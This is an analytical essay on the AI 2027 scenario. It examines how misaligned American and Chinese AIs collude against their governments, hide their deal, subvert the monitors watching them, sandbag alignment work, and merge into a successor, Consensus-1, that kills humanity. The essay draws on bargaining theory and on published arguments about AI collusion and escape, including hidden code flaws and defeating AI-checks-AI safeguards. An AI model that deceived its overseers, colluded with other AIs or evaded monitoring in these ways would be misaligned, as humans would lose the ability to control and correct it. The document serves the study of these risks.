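# Bargains between American and Chinese AI systems in the two endings of AI 2027

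## The scenario, its rival AI systems and the problem of credible commitment

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems take over the world and kill almost everyone; in the "slowdown" ending, a committee of American executives and officials keeps control of its AI. In both endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate with each other, hide the real bargain from some or all of the humans they serve, and enforce it by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both.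 Political scientists have long asked whether such bargains can hold between states that do not trust each other.

### Who wrote it, and what they claim for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, directs the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced the scenario. According to the project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

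*AI 2027* was rewritten from scratch many times. Each draft started from the present and was extended by repeatedly asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. According to its home page, the scenario drew on approximately 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Each exercise is a four-hour role-playing game for 8 to 14 people that opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Most of the games end with superintelligence, and a few have escalated into a third world war.

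The year in the title was Kokotajlo and colleagues' single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. They write that from the branch point on, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Every bargain between the AIs comes after that point, so the bargains are better read as worked hypotheses than as predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible course, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. The resulting slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They think slowing down is the better choice at the branch point, but they reject many of the decisions that follow and call the ending's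 assumptions about technical alignment optimistic.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, as AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported later that year that the project's forecasters had shortened their timelines slightly again. They judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace; at 75 percent, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. They also decided that their forecasts would from then on assume the fastest technically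 feasible progress, with no government slowing it down. They had not been clear on this point before.

In the story, the Chinese government begins in mid-2026 to merge the country's best AI researchers into one collective under DeepCent, which runs about six months behind OpenBrain. In the same update, the forecasters put the real gap at about four months by one index of capability and suspect that the index understates it, so the race is about as close as they imagined. They see no sign of the merger, though they add that they are not China experts. Without it, China lacks the single leading project that a two-sided bargain needs.

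### The vote that splits the story

An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers or overseers intended, and misaligned otherwise. OpenBrain sets out the intended goals in a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it, but the company has no reliable way to look inside a model and confirm that the training worked.

OpenBrain's training has failed with Agent-4, its model of September 2027. Agent-4 wants to go on doing research and to increase the power of its many copies. It quietly holds back alignment work that might expose it, and plans a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than the Spec. OpenBrain's safety team finds clues but no proof. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception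 and AI takeover, sometimes in the middle of unrelated work.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, for continued use in one and for a slowdown in the other, so two changed votes would turn one ending into the other.

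In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the American government's trust, and in 2028 it agrees with DeepCent-2, the misaligned Chinese AI, to support each other's interests against the humans. The two countries arm themselves heavily, then make peace in 2029 on terms the AIs propose, under which Consensus-1 replaces both systems. Consensus-1 in fact serves the AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

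In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds from older models, forcing them to reason in plain English that humans can check. By April 2028 this work has produced Safer-4, a superintelligence that follows its American overseers. DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too, and in July 2028 it secretly offers to betray the Chinese government. The two AIs divide the resources of space and conceal the deal with a public peace treaty that Consensus-1 will enforce. Around 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government under American control follows.

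| System | Ending | Whose interests it serves | Rough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Both, until the slowdown shuts it down | Its own | Better than any human at AI research; 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed |
| Agent-5 | Race | Agent-4's | Far beyond top human geniuses in every field by mid-2028 |
| DeepCent-2 | Race | Its own, which differ somewhat from Agent-5's | Mildly superhuman in early 2028 |
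| Safer-4 | Slowdown | The Oversight Committee's | Vastly smarter than the top humans in every domain; almost a million copies at 40 times human speed |
| DeepCent-2 | Slowdown | Its own | Superhuman at everything, but the weaker party to the deal |
| Consensus-1 | Both | Those of its two designers, as their deal fixes them | No rival |

Safer-4's loyalty is less secure than the table makes it look. AIs wrote most of the safety case and most of the tests, and the human researchers cannot keep up with the work. The researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. The story continues as if Safer-4 were aligned.

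### Why two sides who would both lose by fighting can still fail to agree

Suppose two business partners split up and quarrel over $100,000 in the firm's account. If they go to court, each pays $20,000 in costs and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A trial is therefore worth $30,000 to each of them on average, which is half of $100,000 minus the costs. Both would do better to settle on any split that gives each of them more than $30,000, such as $50,000 each, but people still go to court in cases like this.

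Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the same arithmetic, with $100 at stake and a fight that costs each side $20, to ask why states go to war. The $30,000 is each partner's disagreement point, which is what a side expects to get if no deal is made. Nobody sensible accepts less. In general form, let the disputed good have size 1, let side A win a fight with probability *p*, and let the fight cost the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If A's share under a deal is *x*, both sides prefer the deal whenever

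*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of that range is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for agreement. (Where in the range they settle depends on their bargaining strength.) The result holds as long as there is a true probability of victory, neither side is risk-seeking, and the good can be divided. The size of the prize therefore does not explain a war. An explanation has to show what prevented a deal that both sides would have preferred, and Fearon identifies three possible reasons.

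One is private information together with a motive to bluff. If each partner is sure of winning, each values the trial at $80,000, and no division of $100,000 can satisfy them both. The partners could find a deal by comparing their evidence, but a partner with a weak case gains by calling it strong, so the other learns nothing from hearing that it is strong. Fearon proves a version of this for states. In a model where B can announce its resolve at no cost, and A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B announces and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914, the German state secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg" before Russia had warned that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Costly signals such as mobilising troops do carry information, but often because they raise the danger of war.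 Sometimes a side would weaken itself by revealing its strength. Japan in 1904 had a better army than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

A different obstacle remains even when both sides know everything about each other. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be killed. The gunslingers cannot make a credible commitment, which is a promise the other side has reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. The business partners can make one because a court will enforce their settlement, but states have no such court.

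Fearon describes three situations in which this matters. In one, striking first improves a side's odds so much that no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. This happens when a side's chance of winning if it attacks exceeds its chance if it defends by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In another, the disputed object is itself a source of power, so conceding it weakens a side in every later negotiation. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly for that reason. Computing power has the same property in *AI 2027*, where more chips mean faster research and a stronger bargaining position the next month.

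The third situation, a shift in power over time, comes closest to the scenario, and a calculation with Fearon's model shows how it can cause war. Each year two states divide a good worth 1. They value next year's share at nine tenths of this year's, so owning the whole good forever is worth 10. State A would win a war this year with probability 0.5, and from next year on with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 1. If B attacks now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, A will use its new strength to push B down to a tenth of the good each year. Even if A hands over everything this year to keep the peace, B's total is only 1.9. So B attacks, although nobody has lied and both sides could have done better under a lasting compromise. In general B attacks when δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>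 are A's chances of winning now and later, *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's loss from fighting, and δ is the weight on next year. The one solution Fearon sees is for the rising state to give away or limit the source of its new strength.

The human governments of *AI 2027* are in this position. By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, and China, fearing it could never catch up, considers going to war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have been working on technology to verify an agreement, but neither believes it can guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's reasons to the real-world version of this problem, and puts more weight on commitment than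 on private information.

Fearon's remaining explanation for war is a dispute over a good that cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He doubts that it explains much, and his abstract omits it. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. Failing that, the two can draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The lottery suggests why, since it gives each side a fair chance at the good but works only if the loser accepts the result. Indivisibility hardly matters for the AIs' bargains, because the resources of space can be divided into shares of any size.

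The argument so far treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon does so deliberately, but he grants that leaders who profit from wars in which other people die are very important in practice. Economists call this kind of conflict a principal–agent problem: one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but cannot fully observe the agent's own aims. A lawyer who bills by the hour may favour a trial that the client would rather avoid, and two lawyers negotiating in private could settle a case on terms that suit themselves. In *AI 2027* the governments are the principals and the AIs are their agents. The usual remedy is to monitor the agent, but this works badly because Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it. Once the AIs do the negotiating, the outcome depends on their own costs and disagreement points. A peace that leaves both AIs better off can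 therefore be fatal to the people on both sides, as it is in the race ending.

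## Race ending, 2028: two misaligned AIs side with each other against humans

*AI 2027* describes the pact between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in a single sentence. By mid-2028, Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's computers almost autonomously. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials nearly always accept its advice, and it has subverted the system that monitors it. Only DeepCent-2 really understands what is happening. Mildly superhuman in early 2028 and naturally suspicious of its rival, it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if given the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, so they are not automatic allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

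Both AIs then press for weapons. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can resist them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan production and most regulations do not apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, though most of the new capacity goes into building more factories.

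The buildup suits both AIs, because each country's weapons justify the other's. It also weakens the humans' main remaining advantage, their control of factories, armies and nuclear weapons. AI 2027 leaves open whether the AIs planned the buildup together. Two AIs that distrusted each other would also arm their own countries, so neither could tell from the other's behaviour whether it was keeping the pact.

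The race ending also omits how the AIs communicated, what each promised and what would happen if one cheated. The slowdown ending includes all three details for its own deal. Consensus-1, the joint successor that could enforce a bargain in the race ending, arrives only in 2029. Until then, the pact most likely holds because each AI is better off keeping quiet.

### What else DeepCent-2 could have done

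DeepCent-2 could have warned Beijing about Agent-5, and Beijing would have been receptive. In late 2027 Chinese safety researchers give the General Secretary a case for misalignment that leaves him "genuinely scared". He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but the US President turns him down. However, DeepCent-2 recognises Agent-5's plan because it would do the same, so explaining how it knows would invite Beijing to examine it more closely and might get it shut down. Beijing could do little with the warning anyway. Washington trusts Agent-5 and has already refused to pause, so the Chinese government would be left with threats or force.

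Trying to catch up would be safer for DeepCent-2 in the short run, but it would probably lose, and it would have less to bargain with each month. DeepCent is three months behind at the end of 2027. Agent-5's copies think at about 200 times human speed, so in three months each copy can do about 50 years of human thinking. China also has only 10 percent of the world's computing power in 2027, compared with 70 percent for American companies, and DeepCent's research moves at half OpenBrain's pace.

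If DeepCent-2 tried sabotage over the internet, it would face a much better hacker. A physical attack looks more promising, and Chinese hawks have already urged action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. But cutting off new chips would not disable the ones OpenBrain already has, and it could start a war. DeepCent-2 would be vulnerable in a war because about 60 percent of China's computing power is at one site, beside the Tianwan nuclear plant.

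DeepCent-2 gives up little at first by allying with Agent-5, though making contact is a gamble. If Agent-5 had been loyal after all, DeepCent-2 would have confessed to Washington's own AI. The larger risk comes later, when Agent-5 no longer needs help and has to decide whether to share. Under Fearon's model of shifting power, this risk gives DeepCent-2 a reason to fight instead. The more a declining side cares about the future, the smaller the loss of power that makes attacking worthwhile. An AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present therefore has reason to attack at once if it expects almost any fall in its chances, unless the stronger side can commit itself to sharing.

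The model has only two players, though, and DeepCent-2 also has to worry about the humans, since a fight between the AIs could expose them both. The arms buildup may also slow DeepCent-2's decline by giving it an arsenal that Agent-5 has to take seriously. On these assumptions, an alliance is DeepCent-2's best option, but a poor one, because it depends on a promise that nothing yet enforces.

### Why the stronger AI bargains at all

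Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup as early as December 2027, but it holds back because the humans could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny part of the resources it could ever reach, but it could lose everything in a failed coup, since humans still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities.

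The same reasoning favours a deal with DeepCent-2. Suppose a fight with China carried a 5 percent chance of losing everything. Agent-5 would then gain from any reliable deal that gave away less than 5 percent of what it stood to win, and it would lose almost nothing more by spending years arranging the deal. The danger could come from China's military rather than from DeepCent-2's own intelligence. In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen Culp doubts that the weaker AI could verify such a deal, but even he thinks it might easily get China to bomb American data centres.

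DeepCent-2's silence is also valuable to Agent-5, because DeepCent-2 is the only observer that understands what Agent-5 is doing. Agent-5 can secure that silence by promising something later, which requires it to give up nothing now. For the same reason, DeepCent-2 cannot take the promise as evidence that Agent-5 will keep it.

### The case that capable AIs will cooperate and leave humans out

The idea that rival AIs would side with each other against humans predates AI 2027. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, describes a hypothetical world of humans and 20 superintelligences with different goals. In Yudkowsky's view, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humans. To do so, they need only prefer a share of the future to a fight over it, and be able to predict reliably, by reasoning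 about each other's code, who will keep a bargain. Humans cannot reason that way about a superintelligence, so they cannot join.

Yudkowsky's example is aimed at the common safety proposal of having one AI check another's work. An AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs some molecular machinery, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design for the humans. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves the design, so it does not need to know that this one wants paperclips. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it approves the design, and the humans' safeguard fails. In a simpler version, which Consensus-1 repeats on a larger scale, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

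In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what this example assumes if the AIs are neural networks like today's. The staple-maker must be able to rewrite its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to bind itself to the commitment. The paperclip-maker must understand neural networks well enough to read the commitment in those weights. The AIs must probably also have hidden this understanding from humans, who could otherwise read the commitment themselves. Carlsmith thinks the ability to rewrite and read weights in this way is quite a lot to expect of AIs only somewhat smarter than humans, though Yudkowsky generally has much more powerful ones in mind.

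The 2028 pact falls between these cases. Agent-5 is as capable as Yudkowsky's argument needs, but DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman when the story introduces it. DeepCent-2 also has the greater need to verify compliance, because Agent-5, as the stronger partner, will find it easier to cheat.

Some philosophers think a bargain can hold even when one side has to act first. In a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller who would refuse to pay once safe is left in the desert, so it is better to be someone who pays. Carlsmith describes how AIs might use this reasoning. An early model hides a flaw in some code so that a later model can escape, because it predicts that the later model will return the favour. The later model does so because the help depended on that prediction.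 The argument works only if whoever helps first can predict the other accurately. In 2028 DeepCent-2 helps first, and it has to predict the behaviour of a far more capable AI.

Two AIs with similar enough goals might not need a bargain. Carlsmith expects that models trained in similar ways will usually be closer in values to each other than to any given human, and that different versions of one base model may have much in common. In 2027, DeepCent deploys and retrains stolen weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-5, so the two AIs might share more than their rivalry suggests. But Carlsmith also points out that different training can give AIs very different motives, and in the story the two still need an agreement.

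*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) argues that AIs might respect checks and balances among themselves and still act towards humans as an unchecked government. This is a response to the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

### The case against collusion, and the reward for informing

Collusion gives each member a chance to betray the others. Humans could reward an AI that exposed a rival's plot, and the informer would also be rid of a competitor. Whether the reward is tempting depends on what the AI wants. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can make a dozen paperclips now or take a small chance of making 10<sup>70</sup> of them after a takeover. It gambles even at very poor odds if it values every paperclip equally, but takes the dozen if it mainly wants there to be at least one. An AI with modest goals might accept an offer from Beijing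 that an ambitious one would refuse. The humans would have a commitment problem too, because they would have to convince the informer that they would not shut it down afterwards.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI may inform on another without expecting any reward. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, points out that developers can train many systems and keep the ones that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, so the check depends on what training selects for rather than on what the AI hopes to gain. He also doubts that AIs will read each other's code early on, because their internal workings will probably be so messy that they will have to study each other's behaviour with the same kinds of tools humans use.

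In *AI 2027*, one AI does report on another. Agent-3, an older model that is itself misaligned, exposes Agent-4's sabotage. The safeguard fails in the race ending because the humans discount the warning and then weaken the monitoring. After the vote to carry on, OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, because Agent-3 costs more to run than the much smarter Agent-5.

Eric Drexler has made the most systematic case that developers can prevent collusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) asks when question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, could jointly deceive their users. Collusion is easier among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many different AIs with limited contact, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the safer arrangement.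 They might ask several different systems for answers, have others look for mistakes, and give each system one task at a time with no memory of the rest. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* presents this as a way to make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. Drexler has stressed in reply to critics that the argument does not depend on keeping the AIs weak.

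Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 meet most of Drexler's conditions for successful collusion. There are only two of them, they persist over time, and each can watch what the other does to its country. One condition works against them, because either could wreck the plan by revealing it to humans. The story doesn't describe their communication channel, so how freely they can communicate is unknown.

Yudkowsky and Drexler could both be right. Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangement of superintelligent systems does not collude, and that developers build it and keep to it. In *AI 2027* no one can do this, because each country builds its own AI, no authority governs the contact between them, and by 2028 Agent-5 controls the computers on which any safeguards would run. Yudkowsky's much broader conclusion requires that AIs in general can verify each other's promises and that humans cannot offer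 any of them a better deal. His argument is most convincing for AIs far beyond human ability and weakest for systems like DeepCent-2 in early 2028.

The two AIs can keep their pact without verification for a while if it only requires them to stay silent. Each fears the humans and would endanger itself by exposing the other. (A 2026 sequel to the scenario uses mutual dependence of this kind to hold an alliance together.) But the silence depends on the humans remaining dangerous, and the arms buildup makes them less dangerous every month, while giving each AI more to fear from the other's weapons.

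## Race ending, 2029: Consensus-1 and the merging of two sets of goals

By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before being noticed, and flocks of bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. When the two governments make peace that year, they expect Consensus-1, the joint successor the AIs have proposed, to have the goal of helping America, China and everyone else flourish. The United States replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China replaces the chips that run its own AI, both under international monitoring.

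Consensus-1 is a compromise between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which use the joint design to settle their own differences. The governments believe the compromise is between themselves. Once Consensus-1 has replaced the two AIs, it waits until mid-2030 to attack, because its chance of success rises as it gains power. In the meantime, most people conclude that someone must have solved alignment.

### Whose goals Consensus-1 inherits

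On the American side, Agent-4 built Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and Consensus-1 in turn serves Agent-5. AI 2027 calls Agent-4's goals, which centre on research and power, a "complicated kludgy mess". Agent-4 is honest and harmless, as the Spec demands, only when that helps it achieve them. When it designed Agent-5, it had not worked out what it ultimately wanted and left the details for later.

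At the close of the race ending, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered human-like creatures sit in offices all day, excitedly approving of the research, because that satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. A note adds that this utopia also represents Agent-4's Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, which may want somewhat different things, but it leaves out what DeepCent-2 got from the deal because the details "didn't seem important".

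Each step from Agent-4 to Consensus-1 also has to preserve the earlier system's goals. Gatlen Culp doubts that even the first step would succeed, giving Agent-4 a 7.4 percent chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in the month that the story allows, and a 21.3 percent chance of believing that it had succeeded. Culp says these figures are intuitions, but the worry is reasonable. If Agent-5's goals differed slightly from what Agent-4 intended, Consensus-1 would inherit the error, and nobody would still have the power to correct it.

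### Compromise goals or a binding treaty

In a note on coordination technology, Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for two kinds of joint successor AI. It could carry out a compromise between the parties' interests, or it could be bound always to obey a treaty the parties have agreed to. These two AIs would behave differently.

Suppose someone discovers a new source of energy that neither party foresaw. An AI with compromise goals would work out how much the energy is worth to each side and use it accordingly. A treaty-bound AI would look for a clause that covers the case, and if there were none, it would need another way to decide. But the parties to a treaty can read what they are agreeing to. Goals are harder to write down, and a small mistake in them would affect everything the AI did. Consensus-1 has compromise goals, both in the public description and in fact.

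### Where the idea came from

The proposal is much older than *AI 2027*. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the futurist mailing list SL4, Wei Dai (2008) began with the example of two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because the people who run a company do not always act in its interest.

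Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third AI and giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical scores for how much an agent values each outcome. Each of the original AIs would have to check only the new AI, while it was being built. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

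Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, described the same move as a "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), and LessWrong's *Values handshakes* page takes its account of the term from that essay. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. A war could destroy either AI, waste resources, leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, or provoke the loser into wrecking everything. Fighting also has little point if both can predict who would win. So if the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of victory, both rewrite themselves as a new AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

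Alexander thought AIs that trusted each other would prefer this to dividing the universe, because a merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited better and would present a united front to outsiders. The deal in the race ending is recognisably the same. But the essay was an April Fools' Day speculation that went on to derive something like God from such mergers, so it is hardly evidence that AIs could carry one out.

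The economist Robin Hanson hoped that future AIs would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai objected that AIs that can merge do not need laws between them. In the race ending, only one AI is left by the end of 2029, so there are no rival AIs whose laws could also protect humans.

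Dai also thought safe AIs would be at a disadvantage if merging helps AIs compete. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works apparently could not merge with one that does not, because the humans could later undo whatever the two had agreed. Agent-5 can offer DeepCent-2 a permanent deal partly because humans can no longer correct Agent-5.

### What a weighted sum of goals would do

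Write *U*<sub>1</sub> for Agent-5's utility function and *U*<sub>2</sub> for DeepCent-2's. An AI of the kind that Dai proposed would maximise

*w*·*U*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)·*U*<sub>2</sub>,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much Agent-5's goals count.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a joint agent serving two parties must act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. The parties must agree on how likely every outcome is, and each must want to maximise its expected utility. The agent's plan must also be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

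*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a geometric argument for its version of the theorem. Each plan the joint AI could follow is a point on a graph, with one parent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Since the AI can choose between plans at random, the points fill a region with no dents. The Pareto-optimal plans lie on its outer edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

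The theorem does not specify the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an AI that served one parent and ignored the other would also be Pareto-optimal. The parents have to bargain over *w*, and they must first agree on a scale for their utilities, because multiplying *U*<sub>1</sub> by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. In the examples here, each parent's utility is 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets everything.

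Suppose that the two AIs want entirely different things and that each values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. If the merged AI spends a share *x* of all resources on Agent-5's goals and the rest on DeepCent-2's, its score is

*w*·*x* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)·*x*.

The AI devotes all its resources to Agent-5's goals when *w* is more than one half, because the score then rises with *x*, and to DeepCent-2's when *w* is less than one half. At exactly one half, every division scores the same. A weighted sum therefore cannot produce Alexander's 60–40 mix if the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have linear values. With *w* at 0.6, the mix scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while all paperclips scores 0.6. The thumbtack AI would foresee this and refuse to merge.

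Dai (2008) had noticed the difficulty within two months of proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* describes a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each want at least 60 percent of the universe and count anything less as failure. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The weaker AI would agree only if it got close to an even chance, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. The original AIs could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building an AI to pursue the winner's goal. Critch's model similarly lets the joint AI pick a plan at random at the start and then keep to it.

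The problem largely disappears if the parents have diminishing returns. Let each parent's utility be the square root of its share, so that it needs four times the resources to be twice as well off. The merged AI now maximises *w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(1 − *x*). It stops shifting resources towards Agent-5's goals when the last bit adds as much to one side of the sum as it takes from the other, which happens at

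*x* = *w*<sup>2</sup> / (*w*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>).

With *w* = 0.7 this is 0.49 / 0.58, so Agent-5's goals get about 84 percent of the resources and DeepCent-2's get 16.

| Weight on Agent-5's goals | Agent-5's share if values are linear | Agent-5's share with square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any division is equally good | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 84% |
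| 0.9 | 100% | 99% |

The parents therefore cannot simply use the division they consider fair as the weight. To get a 70–30 split with square-root utilities, they would have to set *w* at about 0.6. To find the right weight, each must know how quickly the other's returns diminish, and each may gain by misrepresenting its own. Critch lists this among the problems that a workable negotiation method would still have to solve.

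The scenario does not describe the two AIs' utilities in this detail. Agent-5 is very patient because it is reluctant to risk resources that it could reach later, which suggests that its values are closer to linear than most people's. But resources differ in what they are good for, which makes even a linear merger less lopsided. With *w* at 0.6, the merged AI would use a resource for DeepCent-2's goals whenever it was worth more than 1.5 times as much for those goals as for Agent-5's. The two AIs may also share some goals. If both value research, one laboratory can serve them both, and they have less to divide.

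### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties hold the same beliefs. Critch's paper, and a later one with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, work out what happens when their beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

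If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No robot with fixed weights would follow it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake, and if her weight is lower, Bob gets it.

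The plan is in effect a bet, and Critch and Russell show that every Pareto-optimal plan settles bets of this kind as it goes along. The joint AI has to judge how well an action serves each parent by that parent's own beliefs. It must also multiply each parent's weight by the probability that the parent gave to what the AI has since observed. If the observations are *o*, and the parents gave them probabilities *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and *P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*), the first parent's share of the total weight becomes

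*w*·*P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) / [*w*·*P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) + (1 − *w*)·*P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)].

If the parents start with equal weights, and an event happens that one thought 90 percent likely and the other 10 percent, their weights become 90 to 10. After a second event like it, they are about 99 to 1. Small disagreements also add up. A parent that gives each of ten events a 60 percent chance, where the other gives 40, will have over 98 percent of the weight if all ten happen. A parent with poor forecasts can therefore lose nearly all its influence over the joint AI, even though it was right to accept the terms given what it believed.

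Dai's message about failed mergers had included a case of this kind. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Opening it is worth 3 units of utility, and each attempt costs money worth 2. Each AI is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Separately, each expects 2.7 from an attempt, which is more than the 2 it costs, so each tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. Knowing this, the AIs would not merge. Critch's rule keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so the merged AI can still value each attempt using the beliefs of the original AI that suggested it.

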